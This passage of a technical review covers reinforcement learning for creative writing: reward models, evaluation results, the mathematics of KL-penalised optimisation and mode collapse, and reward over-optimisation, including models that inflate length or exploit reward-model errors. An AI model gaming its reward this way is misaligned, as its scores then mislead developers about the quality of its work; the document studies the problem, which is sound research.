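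The reward came from a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters. The developers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote explanations for the judgements. They first trained the reward model on about 1,400 pairs for which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which story it was shown first. They then improved it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on further pairs that several commercial models had judged unanimously. To train the storyteller, they used the reward model to compare each draft with a randomly chosen draft from the same group. The draft received a reward of +1 if it won and −1 if it lost.

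Jia and colleagues, also at Alibaba, used a similar reward. Their judge writes criteria for the request, critiques two responses and scores both from 0 to 10. A response receives an advantage of +1 if it beats a random member of its group and −1 otherwise, and the team discards very one-sided groups. They trained Writing-Zero this way from a base model and Writing-R1 from a company model that had been through SFT. Human readers compared only Writing-R1 with other models, on 166 requests. The readers in *Rewarding Creativity* judged responses to 300 prompts.

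| Trained model | Compared with | Better | Same | Worse | Better, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Its SFT model | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% | 81% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Reinforcement learning with a scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 76% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% | 70% |
| Writing-R1 | Its SFT model | 28.3% | 63.9% | 7.8% | 78% |
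| Writing-R1 | Reinforcement learning with a scalar reward | 16.9% | 72.3% | 10.8% | 61% |

Both systems improved on the model they started from. In both cases, readers who expressed a preference chose the trained model about four times out of five. The win rates differ, at 72% and 28%, mostly because nearly two thirds of the verdicts on Writing-R1 were ties. Those readers may have been freer to call a tie, or the change in the writing may have been too small to notice on most requests.

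*Rewarding Creativity* doesn't state how many people judged the stories or how closely they agreed. The judges may also have shared the tastes of the screenwriters whose choices trained the reward model, a weakness also present in Ziegler and colleagues' results. The published algorithm adds an SFT loss to each update, so some of the gain over the SFT model may come from further imitation of the novels.

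Neither paper settles whether a generative reward is better than a scalar one. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the scalar model agreed with screenwriters on only 54% of test pairs, close to guessing, while the generative model agreed on 68%. The paper therefore compares a moderately accurate reward with a very weak one. The generative reward still won 62.7% of comparisons when both sides used the same optimisation, so the rest of the method was not responsible for the whole difference.

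In Jia and colleagues' study, by contrast, the scalar model was more accurate, matching people's choices on 65% and 63% of the pairs in two writing tests, compared with 58% and 55% for the generative judge. Readers still preferred the model trained with the generative judge, but only by 28 verdicts to 18, with 120 ties. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The two training runs also used different algorithms, so the reward model was not the only difference between them.

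Liao and colleagues, at Tencent, tested a scalar reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons by people. Their main experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B and added the deduction for broken rules. On 200 writing requests, human annotators preferred a model trained with the deduction to one trained on the writing reward alone in 45.5% of cases, and to one trained on a plain average of the two signals in 33.5%. These rates are hard to interpret without the shares of ties and losses. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining cases and would be correct only if all those cases were ties. The human evaluation also left out the original model, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning improved on the starting point.

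Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, made that comparison using a reward that involves no preference data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to plan the next chapter of a novel, and a frozen copy of the model wrote the chapter from the plan. A plan earned a higher reward the more it raised the probability that the frozen copy gave to the novelist's actual chapter. Gurung and Lapata estimated that their judges, who worked in creative writing, would prefer the trained system to the original model 76.5% of the time, and to the original model with untrained planning 64.7% of the time. Each estimate rests on only 20 judgements, so the lead over untrained planning could be due to chance. In early trials, the judges almost always preferred the novelist's own chapter to the generated ones.

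### Gains that model judges found

The evidence for Writing-Zero itself comes only from scoring by models. Writing-Zero was trained from Qwen3-32B-Base using reinforcement learning without SFT. The table compares it with related models on two automatic tests: the company's own set of 211 requests and WritingBench, a public test of more than 1,000 writing tasks.

| Model | Company's test | WritingBench |
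|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Writing-Zero | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Base model trained with a scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| The company's SFT model | 3.31 | 8.56 |

Both tests show a large gain over the base model, but their results differ on whether Writing-Zero is better than the SFT model. The judge in the company's test is a scalar reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on preferences between responses to the same 211 requests. They report that its judgments closely match people's on this set, which is expected because it was trained on the set. A different model supplied the reward for training Writing-Zero, but the company built both reward models from its own preference data.

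Wu and colleagues' main test is more closely linked to their reward. They pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on 30 billion more tokens of books and other long texts, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for writing quality, length and format. The test compares the model's responses to 100 requests with those of six other models and summarises the results as an Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss. The model reached 1,447, compared with 964 for an SFT version. Its rating was 1,221 without the extra pretraining, and 668 without both the extra pretraining and the written plan. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which the team also used to build its writing reward model, so both may give high scores for qualities that readers don't value.

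The team therefore ran a second comparison on 200 requests, judged by GPT-4.1, a model from a different developer. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model's win rate was above 62% against each of six rivals. Three human annotators also favoured it over DeepSeek R1 and the much larger Qwen3-235B, though by smaller margins and with more ties.

Liao and colleagues also used judges from another developer. Claude Opus 4 compared their model's responses with reference answers. Experts had picked each reference as the best of six responses from leading models. The original Qwen2.5-32B beat the reference 3.9% of the time, which rose to 8.0% after training on the writing reward alone and to 11.6% with the deduction for broken rules. Training on the writing reward alone lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 83.4%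 to 80.4%. With the deduction, the score rose to 86.7%.

A judge from outside the training process can still be badly wrong. Jia and colleagues recorded their highest WritingBench score, 8.87, for their scalar-reward model, whose responses had degenerated largely into gibberish. Wu and colleagues' best model scored lower on the same benchmark, at 8.69.

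## How the pretrained model limits what optimisation can reach

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty balances the reward model's scores against the reference model's probabilities. The distribution that best balances the two has an exact formula, so we can work out before training how strongly the reference model constrains the result.

### The target of penalised training

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability of response y under the model in training, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and r(y) its score. The penalised objective is

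J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the score gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z. Putting that into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

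J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J reaches its maximum at π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind, and DPO relies on the same solution.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But Z cancels when one compares two responses, a and b:

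ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The first term on the right is the advantage a already has over b under the reference model. The second is the difference between their scores, multiplied by 1/β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) uses this ratio to work out when training aims at varied output.

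### Four story openings

Suppose a reference model opens its stories in one of four ways, and an invented reward model gives the highest score to the rarest.

| Opening | Prior | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Dialogue | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| A letter | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.056 |
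| An inventory | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

At β = 1 the probabilities depend almost entirely on the prior. The inventory scores one point more than the weather, which multiplies its odds against the weather by e, or about 2.7, but the weather started out 60 times as likely. The average reward rises only from 1.12 to 1.15. At β = 0.1 the same one-point gap multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The inventory is now 367 times as likely as the weather, and the average reward is 1.96.

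The two openings are equally likely at a β between these values. Setting the ratio to 1 gives β = 1 / ln 60, or about 0.24. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same calculation on a simulated model with 100 possible outputs. Two of the outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the first was more likely under the reference model. The formula predicted that the second would become more likely than the first once β fell below about 0.132. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

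The openings are more evenly distributed in the β = 0.2 column than in the prior. Optimisation can make output more varied in this way when the reward favours what the reference model rarely writes, because the opposing effects of reward and prior roughly balance. At a lower β, the reward outweighs the prior and a single opening dominates again.

Each opening stands for a family of stories with different scores. A family's multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's stories in that family, and when β is small this average depends heavily on the best ones. Suppose every story in one family scores 1, while in another 99% score 0 and 1% score 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 2.7 and 1.1, which favours the first family. At β = 0.1 they are about 22,000 and 4.9 million, so the optimum favours the second family by a factor of 220, although its average score under the reference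 model is only 0.02. Nearly all the stories from that family in the optimum would score 2.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum has the form of a Bayesian update. A Bayesian update takes the prior probability of each possibility, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the optimum, π_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

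In their example, r is the logarithm of the probability that readers find a text inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimum is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If two stories are equally likely under the reference model, but one has a 90% probability of being inoffensive and the other 45%, the first becomes twice as likely as the second. Lowering β to 0.1 weights each story by the tenth power of that probability, as if ten independent judgements had all found it inoffensive, and the first becomes 1,024 times as likely as the second. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as giving a modest update, and a very weak one as giving an update on evidence treated as certain.

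A strict rule is another special case. If the only requirement is that a story contain no swear words, the update sets the probability of every story with one to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and discarding the stories that break the rule.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why developers need the penalty. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and the algorithm explored every possible text, because the average reward falls whenever the model writes a lower-scoring response. They cite losses of fluency and variety in experiments on tasks from translation to story generation.

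Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for caring only about the best output when a user wants a summary of a document. But they note that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. The case is weaker for fiction, because people who ask for a ghost story presumably don't all want the same one.

The Bayesian view also separates two ways training can fail. The developer can define a bad target, or the algorithm can fail to reach a good one. The first failure depends only on the reward, the reference model and β.

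### When the target itself lacks variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the reference model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the target distribution of penalised training often has little variety. The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ on how the formula behaves at the settings developers choose.

In their preprint, GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value of β. At that value, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same prior probability. A reward model's scores are never accurate enough to justify such a preference. Its errors could easily produce a difference of 0.1 between two ghost stories that readers like equally well, and the optimal policy would then practically never produce the lower-scoring one.

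Whether a β of 0.001 is small depends on how it compares with the gaps between reward scores. If the scores of good stories differ by much less than β, the optimal policy keeps roughly the reference model's mixture of them. If they differ by many times β, it concentrates on whichever story scores highest.

When two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the ratio disappears, and their relative probabilities stay as they were under the reference model. If the reward model had given 2.0 to both the weather opening and the inventory opening, the weather opening would remain 60 times as likely at any positive value of β, although lowering β would suppress openings with lower rewards.

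Ties are common with verifiable rewards. A scalar reward model seldom gives two stories exactly the same score, but a judge that marks in whole points from 0 to 10 often does. Among stories with the same score, those the reference model was more likely to write remain more likely after optimisation. If judges also give predictable text higher scores, as the typicality bias hypothesis holds, the difference in probability grows.

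A very small difference in reward can offset the prior. The inventory becomes as likely as the weather when its reward is higher by β · ln 60, which is 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.001. MARA, the remedy proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, adds bonuses of this size for good responses that the reference model rarely gives.

### A probability above zero

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. An appendix proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then π* does too, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The penalty therefore rules out a model that gives any response zero probability.

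The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee variety that a reader would notice. In the four-openings example at β = 0.01, the probability of opening with a letter is still positive, but it is only about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A computer generating a million stories a second would take about 18 million years on average to produce one that opens with a letter. The probability of opening with the weather, which began at 60%, falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

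Juneja and colleagues count a model as collapsed only when it drops some responses altogether, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues define a varied distribution as one that gives every high-reward response a high probability. An optimum can keep every response and still not be varied in this sense, and the formula shows that this happens whenever the gaps between scores are large relative to β. Juneja and colleagues likewise note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

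### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty is reverse KL, which researchers often describe as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one cluster of good answers. They describe forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, as mass-covering. Switching to forward KL might therefore seem an easy way to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a case that hardly applies to language models. When a bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A model flexible enough to match both peaks can bring either divergence to zero, so the choice of divergence makes no difference to the end result.

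In reinforcement learning, the direction of the penalty also changes the target. With a forward-KL penalty, β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number slightly or considerably above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. This assumes that a response with the highest reward has some probability under the reference model. Applied to the four openings at β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.060 for weather, 0.037 for dialogue, 0.018 for the letter and 0.885 for the inventory. The inventory still dominates, though the weather is about 24 times as common as under the reverse penalty.

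The difference between the penalties grows as β shrinks. An inferior opening's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty would leave 0.6% of stories opening with the weather. This helps preserve rare material, but 99% of stories would open with an inventory. Two responses with the same reward still keep their ratio from the reference model, because they have the same denominator.

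Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, see more promise in changing the penalty. They study training on problems with checkable answers, which often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many. They argue that the field has neglected alternatives to reverse KL, and that the right choice can produce more general and diverse reasoning models. This doesn't contradict the algebra, because a different penalty can help in a particular training run even though neither direction of KL guarantees variety at the optimum.

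### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling makes the meaning of a given divergence more concrete. The reference model writes n responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The method involves no training and can only return text that the reference model wrote.

Its divergence from the reference model follows from a short calculation. Rank every possible response by the share u of the reference model's output that scores lower. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws lands at u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

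KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this expression as an upper bound. The same paper bounds the divergence in the other direction, the forward KL, by n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats for n = 16. This bound is much larger because best-of-16 almost never returns the lowest-scoring responses, and forward KL heavily penalises such omissions.

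The actual divergence can be well below the bound when many responses have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the two on constructed examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. The four openings behave in the same way:

| Draws (n) | Upper bound (nats) | Exact KL for the four openings | Share that open with an inventory |
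|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.64 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.75 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.17 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 4.60 | over 99.9% |

The exact divergence can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is the divergence of a model that always opens with an inventory when the reference model does so in one story out of 100. The optimum at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 4.15 nats, close to that of the best of 256 draws.

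Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model uses a device once in 10,000 stories, the device will appear in at most 0.16% of stories with n = 16, however highly it scores. Penalised training has no such cap. It can also achieve a higher reward at a given divergence, because it takes into account the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. For the four openings, the penalised optimum at β = 0.2 has an average reward of 1.55 at a divergence of 1.36 nats, while best-of-16 reaches 1.52 at 1.64 nats.

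By this measure, the early experiments of Ziegler and colleagues moved the model far from its reference. The divergence of 6 nats for descriptive prose corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 draws, and the 10 nats for cheerful prose to picking the best of about 60,000. The prose may still have scored lower than the best of that many continuations, because a model can also move away from its reference in ways that don't raise the score.

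The reference model also limits how much reward any amount of divergence can buy. Suppose that the scores of its responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At the optimum, the average score is then higher by σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so

gain in average reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

No distribution with the same divergence from the reference model can have a higher average score. The maximum gain is 1.92σ at 1.84 nats, where best-of-16 gains 1.77σ, and 4.5σ at 10 nats. If a reference model's stories all have similar scores, σ is small, and even a large departure from the reference model raises the average score only a little. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and rare stories with outstanding scores would raise the maximum gain.

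Korbak and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training, and they list this as one of the regularities the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The formula above gives the same square-root relationship for a series of optima with decreasing β, but it doesn't explain why a single run with a fixed β should follow it before reaching its optimum.

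### Training without the penalty

Some developers leave the penalty out, as Wu and colleagues did for their long-form writing model. The formula for π* doesn't apply without the penalty, because the objective no longer contains the reference model.

The reference model still determines where the run starts, and so which responses the algorithm compares. If training adjusts the logits of the four openings directly, the average policy gradient for each logit is the opening's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average, 1.115. This gives −0.069 for the weather, +0.026 for dialogue, +0.035 for the letter and +0.009 for the inventory. The first updates therefore raise the letter's logit most, by almost four times as much as the inventory's, though the inventory has the highest reward. If the run stops early, inventories may never become common.

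*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen level. In experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at the same divergence, but not the true reward that the score was meant to predict. It also notes that PPO already restrains KL divergence at each step. This slows the model's movement away from its previous version, but many small steps can still take it far from where it began.

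*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. On this account, the penalty only opposes a pressure that exists without it, so developers have to tune β carefully. The case of tied rewards supports part of the argument. If two openings share the highest reward and β is exactly zero, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the objective does not favour keeping both. Even a very small positive β would make the reference model's mixture of the two the single best solution, though training might not reach it.

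### Training that misses its target

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training may not reach the optimum. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded it for either number in the right format. The untrained model gave 1 more often than 2. They trained it with several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1.

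GX-Chen and colleagues present this as evidence for their theory, but the ratio rule predicts that the optimum should preserve the untrained model's ratio between the two answers, since both earn the same reward. An overwhelming initial preference for 1 could explain the runs that ended on 1, but not those that ended on 2, the less likely answer. In those runs, the algorithm must have moved past the optimum or away from it.

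The policy gradient offers a plausible explanation. Suppose a model gives the answer 1 40% of the time, the answer 2 20% of the time, and a badly formatted answer the remaining 40%. If either well-formatted answer earns a reward of 1 and a badly formatted one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. The average gradient on an answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the answer 1 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the answer 2. As the model learns the format, the ratio of the more common answer to the less common one therefore grows. Once every answer earns the full reward, the average gradient from the reward is zero, but chance differences between batches can still shift the ratio in either direction. The penalty moves the ratio back towards its original value, but only weakly when β is small. Some of the lost variety would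 then come from the training process and not from the target.

Real training departs from the theory in other ways. Korbak and colleagues note that the optimum may be a distribution that no setting of the language model's parameters can produce. The update may also follow the wrong gradient. Shah and colleagues found such an error in the usual form of GRPO's penalty, and GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL by accident. The responses used for an update often come from an older version of the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, ask how each form of the penalty should weight these responses for the update to follow the intended gradient exactly.

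Zhang and colleagues also update the reference model during training, which changes the limit. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model and trains again with the same reward. The second optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/β), or π_ref · exp(2r/β), the same as a single run with half the β would produce. Ten rounds at β = 1 would turn the mild preferences in the four-openings table into the extreme ones at β = 0.1, even though the model stayed close to its current reference in every round.

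### Text that the reference model almost never writes

According to the formula, optimisation can reach any text whose reward is high enough. If the reference model uses a way of telling a story once in a trillion samples, and it scores 4 points above everything else, then at β = 0.1 this advantage multiplies its odds by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. It would appear in more than 99.999% of the optimal model's samples.

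A training run would almost certainly never sample it. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million samples for each style, and the probability that it would appear even once in that many is about one in 500,000. For very unlikely text, sampling therefore sets a much stricter limit in practice than the formula does.

The formula treats each response as a separate item, but an update to a real model also changes the probabilities of texts the model never sampled. A model that earns high scores for opening with a letter might also become more likely to open with a diary entry or an inventory, because it represents these as similar documents, or it might become less likely to. The formula does not predict which, so researchers investigate by drawing many samples from a model before and after training.

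The reward is also less reliable for text unlike the reward model's training data. If such a text gets a high reward by mistake, the optimum multiplies its probability by the same factor as for a text that deserves that reward.

### Which model supplies the prior

Korbak and colleagues describe the prior as a pretrained language model, which fits runs that start from a base model, such as Writing-Zero. More often, reinforcement learning starts from an SFT model, so the prior reflects the example responses used in SFT as well as the pretraining text.

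SFT can tighten the limit considerably. Suppose the prior in the four-openings example belongs to a base model, and the developers then fine-tune it on examples that contain no inventories. The inventory's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the letter's rises by the same amount. With the same rewards and β = 0.1, the inventory's share of the optimum drops from 93% to 11%, and the letter's rises to 75%. The inventory would need another 0.46 points of reward (β · ln 100) to regain its old odds against the weather.

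Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also loosen the limit. If the examples include enough inventories to raise their probability to 10%, the model will sample them often during reinforcement learning and can quickly learn whether they score well. The novel excerpts in the SFT data for *Rewarding Creativity*, for example, presumably made its reference model more likely than an ordinary chat model to make the choices a novelist would.

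The prompt also changes the prior, because every probability in the formula is conditional on the prompt. A model that opens one story in 100 with an inventory when asked only for a story may do so nearly every time if the prompt asks for an inventory. So if a tuned model never opens a story this way without being asked, it may have lost the ability during SFT or reinforcement learning, or it may still do so on request.

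## When the score rises and the writing does not improve

A reward model's score is an imperfect estimate of what readers would prefer. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both favour texts with high scores, including texts whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation begins when raising the score further no longer improves the writing.

### Selecting for quality and for error

Suppose that a story's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two vary independently from story to story, each along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer draws 100 stories and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that story's score is 3.5, of which 1.8 is quality and the rest is error. The reward model's errors average zero across all stories, but a story with a large positive error is more likely to score highest, so the winner's error is usually positive.

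Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. Under these assumptions,

expected quality = score · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If the reward model's errors have three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of any gain in score is a gain in quality. But in this case quality never falls as the score rises, so ordinary random error can't explain why heavily optimised writing gets worse.

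A rare but serious mistake in the reward model can raise the score without improving the writing. Suppose one story in 1,000 is all lush description with no plot. Its quality is −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 8.

| Stories drawn | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with the rare mistake | Quality, with the rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
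| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −0.4 |

A set of 16 stories contains a plotless one less than 2% of the time, so the reward model's mistake hardly matters. The chance rises to 63% in a set of 1,000, and a plotless story always gets the highest score when the set contains one. Testing the reward model on ordinary pairs of stories would barely reveal the problem, because few pairs would include a plotless story.

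### Measuring the decline

Tracking real quality through many training runs would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

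The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the team fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which the team set to zero in most of its runs.

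The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 draws. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested its prediction with up to 60,000.

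Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. The decline was weaker with larger proxies, which had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

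These results suggest stopping the run early, before the gold score falls. A KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Knowing when to stop is difficult because a developer who wants to please human readers has no gold model to locate the peak, and has to ask the readers repeatedly during training. A safe divergence for one method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar improvement.

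The gold model only approximates human judgment. If it gives high scores to a kind of text that readers dislike, a shift toward that text looks like an improvement in the experiment.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

The same problem occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The 2022 study's curve for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

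Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that a set of labels can support:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The K part is the previous section's limit on reward at a given divergence, applied to true quality. The other part is a separate limit imposed by the labels, which rises very slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

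Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows with ln(pM). With M = 100,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 11.5 if p is 1 and 6.9 if p is 0.01. But p is a simplified quantity that a developer can't measure directly from a dataset, and the theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others. Under that assumption, a comparison between two ghost stories would give no information about a third, whereas a real reward model can generalise from one story to another.

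The experiments support the slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best gain followed √(ln M) closely, even when about a third of the labels were flipped at random, but for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool. They did not train a language model or use human labels.

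Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. If four models have independent errors, averaging cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the share of the gain that is real in the bell-curve example rises from 50% to 80%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, the share rises to only 62%. Reward models trained on the same preference pairs probably share many errors, since they all learn the labellers' biases. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, including a paper whose title states that it does not eliminate the problem.

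### Length

The most thoroughly studied of these shared biases favours long responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions and dialogue. The average answer to a general question grew from 100 tokens to 230.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the team sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within the bands accounted for only 2% of the gain on general questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. Most of the rest came from longer responses.

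The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

| Preferred to the SFT model | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their verdicts. On general questions, the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and did worse than the length-trained model's responses, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged mere repetition, so the model had to add content. When they removed the penalty, the length-trained model's win rate on general questions fell to 53%.

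None of these tasks involved fiction, but preferences between stories can have the same bias, so Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench's pairs by length.

Balancing the data can make the reward model less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data for general questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to slightly below zero, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Tripling the weight on the KL penalty kept answers to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers only 45% of the time. Every successful control on the training algorithm still left responses longer than the SFT model's.

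A model can evidently score higher on a chat test without becoming wordier. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on one such test, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales rewards to account for length kept the average at 1,178 and still raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8.

Correcting the bias toward wordy answers can also go too far, leaving a reward model with a preference for brevity that story writers might not want. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether five reward models prefer correct solutions to mathematics problems over incorrect ones. An older model chose the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them chose it 81% of the time when it was concise and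 56% when it was wordy.

A correction can also be lost later in training. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward model whose developers had corrected its scores for length. Models trained directly on the scores showed little length bias, but the bias was stronger in models trained with DPO on preference pairs made from the same scores. A preference pair records which response scored higher but not by how much.

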